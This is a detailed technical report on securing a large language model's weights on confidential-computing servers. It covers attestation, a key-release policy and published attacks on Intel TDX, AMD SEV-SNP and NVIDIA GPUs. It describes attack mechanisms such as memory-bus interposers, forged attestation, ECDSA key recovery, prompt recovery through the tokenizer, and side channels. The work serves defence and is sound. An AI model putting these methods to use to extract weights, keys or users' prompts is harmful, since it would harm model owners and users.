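This service releases the VM's disk key during start-up based on the CPU measurements alone and checks the GPUs later, so any weights stored on the disk can be decrypted before the GPUs have been checked. Machines receive customers' work only after the GPU check. An owner using a similar design should encrypt the weights with a separate key and release it only after the GPUs have passed.

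Intel Trust Authority offers composite attestation. It verifies the CPU quote itself, normally forwards the GPU evidence to NRAS, and returns both results in one signed token. One request can cover eight GPUs. The token does not prove that the CPU and GPUs are in the same machine, and Intel allows for the GPU server to be "local or remote". The owner still needs the measured software in the VM to link the CPU and GPUs.

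Engineers from Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA are trying to standardise such tokens. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026), an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), proposes a field that records whether all the components are "provably bound to each other" as true, false or unknown. Another field gives the purpose of the GPU's evidence, so that nobody can pass off a report made for routine management as one made for confidential computing. Under the draft, the owner should release secrets only if every component passes.

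The draft would help key brokers read results from different verifiers. It defines how a verifier reports that the components are bound, but not how the verifier should establish this. It also assumes that GPUs do not share confidential data over NVLink, which is not true for the 140 GB model because it is split across eight H100s that have to share such data. The May 2026 version was due to expire on 22 November.

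Its sample token also shows why an owner should check more than the overall result. That result is a pass, and the CPU passes even though its patch status is "OutOfDate" and two Intel security advisories apply. The GPU also passes, even though the verifier found no reference values for its fuses or for some of its firmware. The token is only an illustration, but a broker that checked only the overall result would release the key.

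### Where is the machine?

Attestation identifies the software a machine is running, but not the building the machine is in. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues note in *Proof of Cloud* (2025) that researchers have extracted secrets from protected CPUs by attaching equipment to the memory, for under $1,000. Intel and AMD exclude such attacks from their threat models. A model owner willing to trust a large data centre's guards to prevent them may therefore want evidence that the machine is there.

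Rezabek and colleagues combine the CPU quote with evidence from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that records what a computer loads as it starts. The cloud provider certifies the TPM as its own, and the verifier checks that the TPM's records and the CPU quote describe the same start-up. This is meant to stop an attacker from combining valid evidence from different machines. The team built a working version on Google Cloud servers with Intel TDX. AMD's SEV-SNP currently lacks the measurements of later start-up stages that the method needs.

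*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes a simpler approach, in which the organisation running the machines signs a certificate for each CPU's unique ID. The verifier compares the certificate with the ID in the CPU's evidence, which took about 5 milliseconds in tests. Rezabek and colleagues' method needs a TPM quote, which takes 300 to 550 milliseconds. Neither delay matters when loading 140 GB of weights, so the stronger reason to prefer Sakurai's design is that it needs no additional chip and works with Intel, AMD and Arm processors.

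Other schemes are available or in development:

- The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a shared registry of CPU IDs and locations. Its members verify machines by methods such as visiting them, and vote on additions.
- Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements let an owner sign for its machines, but only those with Intel CPUs.
- AMD can give a cloud provider's machines a signing key tied to that provider. This covers only SEV-SNP, and AMD seems to intend it only for cloud companies.

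These schemes identify the CPU, so they locate the GPU only if the two are actually connected. Intel's sample token includes a unique identifier for each GPU, and a data centre could list those as well. None of the schemes helps if the data centre's own staff carry out the attack. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a cloud provider would lose more from damage to its reputation than it could gain from an attack. That is plausible for a major provider protecting an ordinary company's model. It is less plausible if a government can compel the provider to cooperate, or if the server is in the building of a customer who wants a copy of the weights.

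### When the secure connection leads elsewhere

The owner also has to be sure that the decryption key goes to the VM that produced the evidence. Attested TLS is meant to ensure this by adding attestation to the handshake that opens an encrypted connection, but research in 2026 showed that common versions can be vulnerable to two kinds of attack. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) describes diversion attacks, which lead the client to a different server from the one it meant to reach. Later work by Sardar and other researchers describes relay attacks, in which the client accepts evidence from one machine while connected to another.

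The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) records the relay flaw as CVE-2026-33697. The flaw affects versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 of Cocos AI, a confidential computing system that runs on both Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP. The evidence is tied to a temporary TLS key but not to the connection itself. An attacker who obtains that key can stand between the client and the genuine service and receive whatever the client sends, including a key for model weights. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, an attacker could get the TLS key through physical access, side channels or transient execution attacks, which exploit work that a CPU does speculatively and then discards. There was no patch when NVD published the record in March.

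Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) analysed seven ways of tying evidence to the handshake in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* and proved all seven insecure. They urge developers to attest after the handshake instead, and the software company Privasys switched to this approach in September. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose another solution in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*. Their method attests where the server's contribution to the TLS key exchange came from and holds back outgoing traffic until the check succeeds.

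Sardar and colleagues call attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing, partly because the flaw's severity score of 7.5 out of 10 is higher than those of several well-known hardware attacks. This comparison is not very persuasive because TEE.fail, for instance, has no score, and Intel and AMD treat attacks of its kind as out of scope.

For weights, the relay flaw probably adds less risk than the score suggests. An attacker who can extract a TLS key from the VM's memory may well be able to extract the weights' decryption key too. The flaw adds more risk when the TLS key leaks for a reason that doesn't affect the rest of the VM, such as a poor random number generator. Sakurai argues that location evidence would also mitigate the attack, but this assumes that only a physical attack could expose the key. Sardar and colleagues maintain that the attacks work without physical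 access.

### A key-release policy for the 140 GB model

Suppose the owner wants to serve the model from eight H100s in a server with Intel TDX. The decryption key stays with a key broker on hardware the owner controls. CENSUS also considered creating and storing a disk key inside the VM, which avoids depending on a network connection. But the owner couldn't revoke that key later, so a broker is the better choice for valuable weights.

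The broker should release the key only if all of these conditions hold:

| Condition | Attack it blocks |
|---|---|
| The CPU quote and every GPU report are tied to a nonce that the broker has just created | Replaying evidence from before someone altered the machine |
| The CPU quote leads back to Intel's root certificate, its patch status is current and its debug mode is off | A fake VM, a CPU with a known flaw, or a VM whose memory the host can read |
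| The VM's firmware, kernel, NVIDIA driver and serving software match the owner's build | Software that copies out the weights or gives the session keys to the host |
| There are eight GPU reports from eight different GPUs | Using one genuine GPU to vouch for the others |
| Each GPU's certificates lead to the broker's own copy of NVIDIA's root, and NVIDIA has not revoked them | A counterfeit GPU, or forged reports made with a stolen key that NVIDIA has revoked |
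| The GPU measurements match NVIDIA's reference values, with none missing | Altered firmware or settings |
| The GPU firmware is at or above the owner's minimum version | Going back to signed firmware with a known flaw |
| Every GPU is in Protected PCIe mode, not CC-Off or CC-DevTools | Reading unprotected GPU memory, or exploiting the developer mode's counters and uncertain protections |
| All four NVSwitches pass their own attestation | Switch firmware that reads the unencrypted traffic between GPUs |
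| The CPU quote contains a hash covering the GPU reports and a public key created in the VM | Attaching borrowed GPU reports to a genuine quote |
| The CPU and GPU identities are on the data centre's signed list | Running the model somewhere an attacker can attach equipment |

The broker then encrypts the decryption key with the VM's public key before sending it. Someone who merely relays the connection gets only ciphertext.

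The owner should put a GPU in CC-DevTools mode and check that the broker refuses to release a dummy key to it before trusting the broker with a real one. Intel's sample token includes a debug status for each GPU but no field named for the confidential mode, and CENSUS relied on software in the VM to check for developer mode.

A minimum firmware version can also conflict with keeping the system stable. When CENSUS installed NVIDIA's 565 driver instead of the 550 version in the deployment guide, the VM crashed. Owners who respond by staying on one version will eventually have to choose between a working setup and a security fix. They should test new versions with a public model before raising the minimum.

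The broker has to treat a missing response as a failure. If the verifier runs in the VM, its requests to NVIDIA's revocation service cross the operator's network, and the operator can block them. A broker that treated a missing response as a pass would then accept a revoked GPU. The broker also has to reject the machine if only seven of its eight GPUs return a report.

The broker cannot take back the key after releasing it. Manifold Labs' service repeats attestation about every 72 minutes, which lets it stop sending work to a machine that no longer passes. But an attacker who obtained the decrypted weights just after one check could copy all 140 GB over a connection of about 260 megabits per second before the next check.

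## What happens to the weights if the confidential VM is broken?

Someone who breaks the confidential VM can get the weights without breaking anything on the GPU. The VM's memory holds the plaintext weights while they load. It also holds a master secret, and Gu and colleagues traced all of the GPU's session keys to it.

The attacker may not have to read much. The operator's disk already holds the encrypted weights file, so one 256-bit key, or 32 bytes, would unlock all 140 GB of the example model. The session keys would do almost as well. A host that had saved the ciphertext from the bounce buffers could decrypt it with the keys that programs use to send data to the copy engines:

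8 GPUs × 8 keys × 32 bytes = 2,048 bytes

Deleting the plaintext weights from the VM after loading would leave those keys in place. It also wouldn't stop an attacker who can both read and change the VM's memory, because code in the VM's kernel could make the copy engines send the weights back out of the GPUs. An attacker could also forge the CPU's attestation without touching the VM, so that the key broker sends the decryption key to an impostor.

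Researchers demonstrated all of this on server CPUs in 2025 and 2026, but none of the demonstrations below extracted a language model's weights from a VM with a confidential GPU.

### TEE.fail

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, October 2025) showed how to defeat Intel's attestation with an interposer that records the traffic between a memory module and its slot. Earlier work had estimated the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. The team built one for under $1,000 from secondhand equipment, using tweezers and simple soldering irons.

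The interposer captures only ciphertext, but Intel's server CPUs encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An attacker who can guess which values a program might store can therefore build a dictionary that translates ciphertext into plaintext. Intel's earlier SGX for client machines did not have this weakness, but it could protect only 512 MB. Intel gave up the stronger encryption to protect up to 1 TB.

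A dictionary would be of little use against the weights, because the CPU encrypts memory in 16-byte blocks. Each block holds eight two-byte weights, which have far too many combinations to list. Cryptographic code is an easier target, since it often looks up values in a small table.

The team attacked the Provisioning Certification Enclave, an Intel-signed program that certifies each machine's attestation keys. For each signature, the program uses a secret one-time number, k, and looks up a table entry for every few bits of k. The interposer could monitor only one of at least 16 memory channels, so the team modified the host's kernel to put the table on that channel. The team also flushed the CPU's caches so that each lookup went to memory. The ciphertexts then showed which entries the program had used, which revealed k.

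In this signature scheme, called ECDSA, anyone who knows k can calculate the private key d. The signature consists of two numbers, r and s, and z is a hash of the signed message:

d = (s·k − z) / r, modulo a public number n

The team needed only one signing operation to steal the key from a fully patched machine with the attestation status "UpToDate". The key let the team sign a quote for any TDX VM it chose to describe, on any CPU, with no TDX protection running.

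The team then tried this on dstack, Phala Network's kit for running software containers in TDX VMs. They combined forged quotes with an NVIDIA report from a different computer, which worked because a GPU report does not identify the VM that requested it. A tool for hosting Jupyter notebooks and a front end for a language model both passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any protection.

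TEE.fail did not break any NVIDIA component. The GPU that supplied the report was genuine and reported its state correctly. But a key broker relying on the same evidence would have released the decryption key for the 140 GB model, and the attacker could have decrypted the file without a GPU.

The attacker also doesn't have to enter the building where the owner wants to run the model. They can use a key from one Xeon server anywhere to produce quotes that look genuine, unless the broker accepts them only from CPUs on a list.

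The team also used an interposer to extract signing keys from OpenSSL inside a confidential VM on AMD's Zen 5 processors. CUDA uses OpenSSL to encrypt the weights, but the team attacked the library's signing code rather than its AES code, so this does not show that the GPU's session keys would leak the same way.

### Why Intel and AMD won't fix it

Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) lists 4th and 5th Gen Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors as affected, and states that such physical attacks remain out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigations because such attacks are out of scope. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel indicated that a microcode update could not change the memory encryption, so current machines will stay vulnerable.

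Intel and AMD had both excluded physical attacks before, which is defensible for a server in a guarded data centre. But NVIDIA relies on them to stop interposers on the CPU's memory, so the exclusion leaves a gap in the protection NVIDIA promises. The gap matters most when the server is on a customer's premises, because the customer has plenty of time to open the machine.

Data-centre guards don't keep out everyone who might tamper with the hardware. When KU Leuven (2025) announced Battering RAM, an earlier interposer attack, it named data-centre maintenance staff and large-scale government surveillance as possible routes and said the attack leaves no trace.

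Chuang and colleagues advise customers to make sure they trust their cloud provider. They also recommend checking where the hardware is located or, as a stricter measure, releasing secrets only to CPUs on an allowlist, as the key-release policy for the 140 GB model does.

Less than a year later, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) presented a more capable interposer that runs at the memory's full speed and takes minutes to install. The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing* (2026) puts the interposer's cost at under $200. The attacker must also control the host's software.

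In DDRop, the interposer causes an error that makes the memory module discard a write, then suppresses the alert that would have reached the CPU. The CPU keeps reading the old data, which still decrypts correctly because the encryption doesn't track its age. On Intel TDX, DDRop used this to forge attestation reports and to put a confidential VM into debug mode. Debug mode lets the host read a VM's memory, so this attack could expose the weights directly, without a dictionary.

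### Breaking AMD's VMs from the keyboard

Several attacks on AMD's SEV-SNP need no physical access, so a remote administrator or an intruder who had taken over the provider's systems could carry them out.

SEV-SNP keeps a table of which VM owns each page of memory, and the hardware checks it before allowing an access. AMD's secure processor, a small separate core, fills in the table before any confidential VM starts. Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026), in *FABRICKED*, found a way to divert those writes away from the table. The server's start-up firmware, which AMD treats as untrusted, sets some of the routing rules inside the CPU, and the team found that rules meant for devices override the rules for ordinary memory. With the table corrupted, a malicious hypervisor could read and write the VM's memory and forge its attestation reports.

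Variants of this approach have continued to work. *BREAKFAST* (2026) describes a second attack on the CPU's internal connections and calls the problem a systemic class of vulnerability. In XCA's *Staleus*, the secure processor and the main cores end up with different versions of the same memory, which gives the hypervisor read and write access to a VM that has passed attestation. XCA's *Mior* (2026) diverts the secure processor's reads as well as its writes to a device the attacker controls, so the start-up checks pass even though the protections were never set up.

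Mior became public in November 2026. AMD's firmware fix for SEV is dated 12 August, but The Hacker News reports that AMD did not plan to send server makers the platform firmware until December. Some servers are probably still exposed.

StackWarp, disclosed in January 2026, affects Zen 1 to Zen 5 processors. It lets the host alter the stack pointer, the register that tells a program where its working data is, for programs running inside the VM. SecurityWeek reports that the researchers reconstructed an RSA-2048 private key and ran code in a VM's kernel. NVIDIA's driver runs in that kernel, so the same access on a machine with a confidential GPU should give the attacker the session keys and control of the GPU. CISPA, the German research centre where the team works, lists a microcode patch that operators can load without a restart.

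Other attacks leak smaller amounts. *SKYFALL* describes how privileged software on the host can sample data that a confidential VM leaves in the CPU's cache. PowerHooK extracts bytes of AES keys by measuring power use through software. AMD considers PowerHooK another way to exploit known vulnerabilities. Neither attack looks practical for copying 140 GB of weights, but a thief who already has the encrypted file needs only its key.

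The owner's main defence against the flaws that AMD has patched is to have the key broker insist on a recent firmware version. AMD designed its attestation keys to make that check reliable. The secure processor starts from a secret root seed and hashes it repeatedly to get a seed for each firmware version v:

seed(v − 1) = Hash(seed(v))

Firmware can calculate the seeds of older versions but not those of newer ones. An attacker who takes over an outdated version should therefore be unable to sign reports as a patched one.

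On Milan, the first EPYC generation with SEV-SNP, this protection has failed. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, ran their own code on the secure processor by exploiting a flaw that AMD had briefly acknowledged in 2021. They could then extract the root seed because AMD had protected the chip's security fuses against reading but not properly against writing. The root seed let them forge a report for any firmware version. The attack needs only software, and requiring a minimum firmware version does not prevent it, so an owner should have the broker refuse all Milan processors.

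### Is Intel safer?

Researchers have published fewer complete software breaks of Intel TDX than of AMD's equivalent, but this is weak evidence that TDX is more secure. Schlüter and colleagues considered testing Intel's processors for the Fabricked flaw but gave up because Intel's checking mechanism is proprietary and undocumented. AMD had published enough documentation and code for them to work with.

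Google's reviewers had access to Intel's code. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) reports that they found a flaw, CVE-2025-30513, that let the host fully compromise a TDX VM. Fixes are available.

Attacks on TDX by outsiders have mostly used side channels. *TDXploit* describes how a host recovered an AES key from a TDX VM after observing 8,986 encryptions. The attack targeted an older AES implementation that uses lookup tables, which OpenSSL disables by default. Modern CPUs have dedicated AES instructions that don't need those tables, so this attack probably doesn't expose the keys for the GPU link.

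### TDXRay reads prompts

*TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) also needs only host software, and it recovers users' prompts. It attacks the tokenizer, the program that splits a prompt into short pieces of text and looks up a number for each one. Each piece has its own location in memory, so someone who sees which locations the tokenizer reads can reconstruct the text.

TDX hides the addresses a VM uses from the host, but the host can temporarily block pages of the VM's memory and receive an alert when the VM next tries to use one. The team combined these alerts with signals from the CPU's cache to narrow each access down to 64 bytes.

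The attacker first has to find the tokenizer's table by sending prompts to the model. For Llama 3.2, which has 128,256 tokens, this took about six hours, and the result stays valid until the program restarts. The team then tried to recover 500 questions, observing each only once and using another language model to clean up the output:

| Model | Average similarity to the original | Recovered perfectly |
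|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 91.5% | 287 of 500 |
| Gemma 3 | 94.2% | 316 of 500 |

Users would be unlikely to notice, since tokenizing a Llama prompt under attack took 62 milliseconds on average.

The tests ran the whole model on the CPU, in a single-core VM. Hornetz and colleagues argue that the attack would also succeed with the model on a GPU, because tokenizing normally stays on the CPU. Their argument is convincing for the basic leak, although a server handling many prompts at once might produce a noisier trace.

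The weights are much safer from this method. It reveals which addresses the VM uses but not what they contain, and a standard model reads its weights in the same order whatever their values are. Weights can still leak in some cases when the calculation runs on the CPU. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) describes recovering weights from Intel SGX using only host software, by tracing the functions that process each neuron's output. With a confidential GPU, those functions normally run on the GPU, where the host can't trace them this way.

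Intel states that software inside the VM can prevent the *TDXRay* (2026) attack by following Intel's guidance on side channels. AMD classes the techniques as known and outside SEV-SNP's threat model. Hornetz and colleagues built a tokenizer whose memory accesses look the same for any text, with a slowdown they consider acceptable. An owner who wants to protect users' prompts should adopt something similar, since neither company has promised a hardware fix.

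### HyperTheft and readable ciphertext

*HyperTheft* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) did target weights, again without physical access. It attacked neural networks running on the CPU under AMD's SEV. The attacker trained a hypernetwork, a neural network that produces another network's weights, to turn patterns in the VM's encrypted memory into working weights. The attacker did not need to know the victim network's structure or have any data it would accept as input. Across more than 8,000 sets of generated weights, test accuracy ranged from 77 to 97 percent.

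These weights imitate the original model's behaviour but are not an exact copy. Doing the same for a 70-billion-parameter model would presumably be far harder.

The attack also depends on being able to read the VM's ciphertext. *Cipher Steal* (2025), which describes a related attack on a network's inputs, says this can be done through software on the host or by tapping the memory bus. CPU makers have since made the software route much harder. AMD offers ciphertext hiding on Zen 5 processors, and a host that tries to read a TDX VM's private memory gets a fixed pattern instead of ciphertext. TEE.fail made reading ciphertext from the memory bus possible again on both Zen 5 and TDX systems.

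A confidential GPU removes most of what HyperTheft relied on. The patterns came from values that the CPU wrote to memory as it ran the network. When the GPU runs the model, those values stay in GPU memory, so a tap on the CPU's memory modules would not capture them.

### Sorting the attacks

Forged attestation can be as damaging as a full break of the VM if the weights' owner has not yet released the key, but it does not give an attacker access to a VM that is already running.

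NVIDIA's Vera Rubin racks use NVIDIA's own CPU, so none of these results applies to them directly. But the results are not evidence that NVIDIA's CPU would do better under the same scrutiny.

| What the attacker gets | With host software only | With host software and physical access |
|---|---|---|
| The VM's memory, including weights and keys | Fabricked, Staleus, Mior and StackWarp (AMD); CVE-2025-30513 (Intel) | DDRop, through debug mode (Intel) |
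| Keys or fragments of memory | Skyfall and PowerHooK (AMD); TDXploit, against older AES code (Intel) | TEE.fail (Intel and AMD) |
| Weights that imitate the model | HyperTheft, if the model runs on the CPU and the host can read ciphertext (AMD) | Possibly HyperTheft's method on newer CPUs |
| Users' prompts | TDXRay (Intel) | Not demonstrated in this group |
| Forged attestation | Fabricked, Mior and the Milan root seed (AMD) | TEE.fail and DDRop (Intel) |

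## Which side-channel attacks fall outside NVIDIA's threat model?

Someone who cannot break into the confidential VM can still learn about it through side channels, which leak information through timing, power use, traffic patterns or shared hardware. NVIDIA's white papers never exclude side channels from the threat model by name. In them, NVIDIA promises to close a few, excludes "sophisticated physical attacks", which may include some others, and does not mention the rest.

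Published attacks on NVIDIA GPUs through these side channels have mostly revealed what a model is doing, such as when it is busy or how long its answers are, rather than its weights. Electromagnetic emissions are the most likely to expose weights, because they can depend on the weights' values.

### What NVIDIA means by "side channel"

Most of the "Side-Channel Attacks" passage in Nertney and Mandakolathur's white paper concerns the server's management controller and the JTAG debugging interface, which confidential mode restricts or disables. Security researchers would not normally call either a side channel, since both can give an intruder direct access to data.

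A change of wording between versions adds to the confusion. In 2023, Nertney called the management controller a "sideband", an engineering term for a separate connection used for control. The 2025 version uses "side channel" instead in almost the same sentence. Nertney also wrote that in CC-On mode "all sideband channels have been closed". In context, this seems to mean management paths, though a reader could take it as a promise to stop side-channel attacks in general.

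NVIDIA says in its announcement of the H100's confidential mode that it disables the performance counters to prevent their use in side-channel attacks.

| Possible leak | Position in NVIDIA's white papers |
|---|---|
| Management controller | Limited to information about the card's health |
| JTAG | Disabled |
| Performance counters | Disabled in CC-On |
| Contents of PCIe traffic | Encrypted |
| Size and timing of PCIe traffic | Not mentioned |
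| GPU caches and address translation | Not mentioned, but VMs do not share a GPU |
| Competition for the CPU's memory | Not mentioned |
| Competition for NVLink | Not mentioned |
| Power use and electromagnetic emissions | Not mentioned, and possibly excluded as "sophisticated" |

A model owner should not assume that NVIDIA promises to prevent leaks its threat model doesn't mention. If a researcher reports one of these leaks, NVIDIA could fix it or reply that it never promised to prevent it.

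### PAGE404 and leaks inside one GPU

Programs on the same GPU share its caches and the hardware that translates memory addresses. When two programs compete for this hardware, the delays can reveal to one what the other is doing. Gu and colleagues cite attacks on both the caches and the translation hardware, and note that attacks on GPU hardware usually assume the attacker and the victim both have direct access to the GPU.

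NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature splits one GPU into partitions that should keep different users' programs apart, but researchers keep finding parts that the partitions still share. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) lists earlier attacks that used memory barriers, page faults and a shared store of address translations, and adds a new one.

They tested the GH200, which joins an Arm CPU to a Hopper GPU so closely that the GPU can read the CPU's memory directly. The GPU counts its reads from each 2 MB stretch of that memory. After 256 reads, NVIDIA's driver moves the 64 KB page that the program is using into GPU memory, where access is faster. They found that the GPU has only 256 of these counters and that all MIG partitions share them.

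A program in one partition can therefore displace a counter that a program in another partition is using. The other program can detect this because its page fails to move when it should. The two programs can pass data between partitions by treating a missing move as 1 and a normal move as 0. This is a covert channel, a side channel that a sender uses on purpose. It carried 8,500 bits per second with 1.5 percent errors, or 15,500 with about 5 percent errors when the programs used two groups of counters.

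The team also spied on a partition that was not cooperating, by timing how long the driver took to move pages, which takes longer when the driver is busy with another user's work. From recordings of about 48 seconds, a classifier identified with up to 94 percent accuracy which of 20 language models was running. When the team trained a classifier on one provider's machine and tested it on another's, accuracy was 72 percent, compared with 5 percent expected from guessing.

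The classifier only identified models from a list of public ones it had been trained on, the largest with about 3 billion parameters, though Nazaraliyev and colleagues call this fingerprinting a model's architecture. The attack did not work out the layers of an unknown model, so it would probably reveal much less about a proprietary one.

The GH200 tests did not cover confidential mode, and NVIDIA's white paper no longer lists Arm CPUs for that mode. An H100 in confidential mode should also be harder to attack this way, because the GPU cannot read the VM's private memory directly and each VM runs its own driver. Assigning the whole GPU to one VM removes the attacker's partition.

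Nazaraliyev and colleagues report that NVIDIA did not consider their findings a security issue. NVIDIA reasoned that the leak was coarse-grained and that untrusted customers do not share NVLink. This response is closer to an explicit exclusion than anything in the white papers, although it covers only one report and does not address confidential mode.

NVIDIA calls the leak coarse, which is fair for the fingerprinting but less convincing for the covert channel, because that channel can carry any data the sender can read. The researchers reject the point about NVLink because their attack does not require the attacker and victim to share an NVLink connection.

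These leaks would matter more if NVIDIA allowed several confidential VMs to share one GPU. Gu and colleagues cite an NVIDIA patent application for such sharing, but the 2025 white paper no longer includes the option.

### A neighbour on a different GPU

Customers with separate GPUs can still share a memory controller, the part of the CPU that reads and writes main memory. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) showed that one customer can use the shared controller to learn about another.

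The attacker's GPU repeatedly reads the attacker's own data from main memory and times each read. These reads take longer when the victim's GPU writes to main memory. The delay depends strongly on how many memory pages the victim writes to. At the same transfer speed, writing across many pages slowed the attacker's reads by about 80 nanoseconds, while writing repeatedly to a small area had little effect.

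The team traces this to the IOMMU, the hardware that controls which parts of main memory each device can reach. Writing to more pages makes the IOMMU look up more addresses, and the lookup tables are in main memory. On one machine, turning off the IOMMU's address translation removed the signal, and turning it back on restored the signal.

| Attack | Best result | What it required |
|---|---|---|
| Covert channel | 20 bits per second, with no errors in 512 bits | A cooperating sender |
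| Inferring the length of answers | Rank correlation of 0.99 | Answers of preset lengths, with clear gaps between requests |
| Inferring refusals | 95.5% balanced accuracy | A model whose refusals are shorter than its answers |

A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the attacker ranked the answers by length without error. The 0.99 comes from favourable conditions, and the correlation was 0.71 to 0.80 when models chose where to stop. In tests of three larger models, the attacker separated the requests correctly in only six of nine runs. Requests a second or less apart merged into one, and the method also failed when the server handled two at once.

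The refusal result is even less general. The 95.5 percent figure comes from a model with only 0.5 billion parameters. In the one usable run with Llama-3.1-8B, the attacker did no better than chance. Mistral-7B gave no signal because it answered most of the forbidden questions at full length.

The covert-channel and language-model attacks ran on a server with RTX PRO 5000 and RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell cards. The experiments on the cause of the delay used two RTX 6000 Ada cards. Song and colleagues report no test in confidential mode, even though NVIDIA lists the RTX PRO 6000 as supporting it. Their attacks crossed the boundaries between processes, containers and user accounts, but they did not test attacks between separate VMs.

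NVIDIA allows multiple confidential VMs on the same Hopper server, according to its *580trd1 trusted computing solutions release notes*. These VMs may share a memory controller, and confidential mode is not designed to hide how busy that controller is.

A confidential VM would probably still be a poor target. The attacks worked only when the model was too large for its GPU, or was set up as if it were, so that the GPU kept exchanging data with main memory. In synthetic tests, the leak disappeared when the GPU wrote less than about 2 GB per second on average. A standard server running vLLM, a popular program for serving models, had no detectable leak in four configurations.

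Confidential mode also makes the vulnerable setup less practical, because encryption slows the link to main memory. At the speeds Asad and Grunseid measured on a B200, fetching the whole example model would take at least 14 seconds per token. Song and colleagues found no leak from a model that took only 1.3 seconds per token, because its traffic was already too sparse. They also got no signal from copies through ordinary bounce buffers, though they did not test NVIDIA's encrypted ones.

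The attack also depends on the direction of the traffic. In the main comparison, sending data from main memory to the GPU changed the attacker's read times by less than a nanosecond, while sending data the other way changed them by 80 nanoseconds for the same amount of memory. The attack therefore mostly detects data the GPU writes back and barely detects weights being loaded.

### What the links reveal

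Besides revealing when the weights are loaded, the size and timing of encrypted PCIe traffic might let the host estimate how many tokens the model is generating. The serving program sends the GPU similar work for each token, so the host might make this estimate if it could count the pieces of work. This follows from the design, but neither Asad and Grunseid nor Gu and colleagues demonstrated it.

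Traffic between GPUs can leak information in a similar way. *NVBleed* demonstrates a covert channel between two GPUs that uses competition for NVLink to send more than 70,000 bits per second, with an error rate of 4.78 percent. In the paper's tests on Google Cloud, an attacker in one VM could also identify which 3D character another VM was rendering in Blender, a graphics program, with a score above 88 percent on a measure that penalises both missed and false identifications.

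Disabling performance counters removes one way to observe NVLink, but a program can still time its own transfers. Encrypting the links wouldn't hide those timings either. In Hopper's confidential modes, customers never share NVLink, so the problem doesn't arise between them. Blackwell allows VMs with several GPUs, so a model owner who rents only some of a server's GPUs should ask whether another customer's traffic can pass through the same switches.

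Some leaks occur outside the server. Song and colleagues cite attacks that recovered words of a model's responses from encrypted network traffic, and others that recovered users' prompts by timing a service's responses. Response times can differ when the serving software reuses work saved from one user's prompt for another's. GPU confidential computing cannot prevent these timing differences, because the software is working as intended inside the VM.

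### Power and electromagnetic emissions

A chip's power use and electromagnetic emissions vary with what it is computing. They can also depend on the numbers being processed, because changing more bits generally takes more energy, so these channels are potentially more dangerous to weights than timing.

It is unclear whether NVIDIA considers power and electromagnetic measurements out of scope. A probe held near the card needs no more access than a PCIe analyser, but NVIDIA mentions only interposers in its goal for basic physical attacks. An owner should assume that NVIDIA promises no protection against these measurements.

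Any operator can carry out the crudest power side-channel attack by putting a power meter on the server. The meter shows roughly when the GPUs are busy, whatever encryption they use. This reveals when the service is in demand but very little about the weights.

Detailed measurements are a more serious concern, but there is little evidence about them for data-centre GPUs. Gu and colleagues group a 2022 study of electromagnetic leakage from GPUs with attacks that usually need direct access to the GPU. That grouping is misleading, since an antenna can pick up emissions without access to the GPU's software.

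The BarraCUDA attack used emissions to recover neural-network weights from NVIDIA's Jetson modules, small computers for robots and similar devices. In this kind of attack, the attacker tries many possible values for a weight and predicts how the emissions should change with the input for each one. The attacker then keeps the value whose prediction best matches the measurements.

The 140 GB model would be a much harder target. An H100 performs thousands of calculations at once, so their emissions overlap, and each of the eight GPUs holds only part of the model. Even an attacker who could recover 1,000 weights per second would need more than two years to recover all 70 billion. But the weights may stay in the same server for months, and an attacker on a customer's premises could repeat the measurements many times. Independent tests on an H100 or B200 would be more useful to owners than another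 way to detect when a model is busy.

### Why timing rarely gives away the weights

Timing attacks show which resources a program uses and for how long. An ordinary language model multiplies matrices of the same sizes in the same order whatever its weights are, so two models with the same structure but different weights look nearly identical to someone who can only measure delays.

If software skips weights equal to zero, its running time could depend on the weights. The timing of a mixture-of-experts model could reveal something about a prompt, because the prompt affects which experts run. Neither timing difference would normally expose a large share of the weights.

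The results so far fit this explanation:

| What leaked | Evidence |
|---|---|
| When a model is active | Song and colleagues |
| Which known model is running | PAGE404 |
| Approximate length of the text | Song and colleagues; PAGE404 |
| Whether the model refused | Song and colleagues, for some models |
| Parts of prompts or answers | Network traffic and response times, in work that Song and colleagues cite; on the CPU, TDXRay |
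| Weights | BarraCUDA, on small Jetson modules |

None of these results came from a GPU in confidential mode. Song and colleagues also mention a 2020 attack that they describe as stealing a model, though it targeted the model's structure, not its weights. The attack exploited leaks that occur when a GPU switches between programs. Assigning the whole GPU to one customer prevents another customer from taking turns on it.

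Covert channels differ from side channels because the sender chooses what to transmit. They can carry weights or keys only if the sender can already read them, so the main danger is from code inside the confidential VM.

### What the defences cost

Whole-GPU assignment costs nothing extra for the 140 GB model, which needs all eight H100s anyway, but the owner of a small model pays for capacity they may not use. Renting the entire server also keeps other customers off the memory controllers and NVLink, but not the operator. Song and colleagues detected a GPU's activity from an ordinary program on the CPU, so a hostile host would not need its own GPU to do this.

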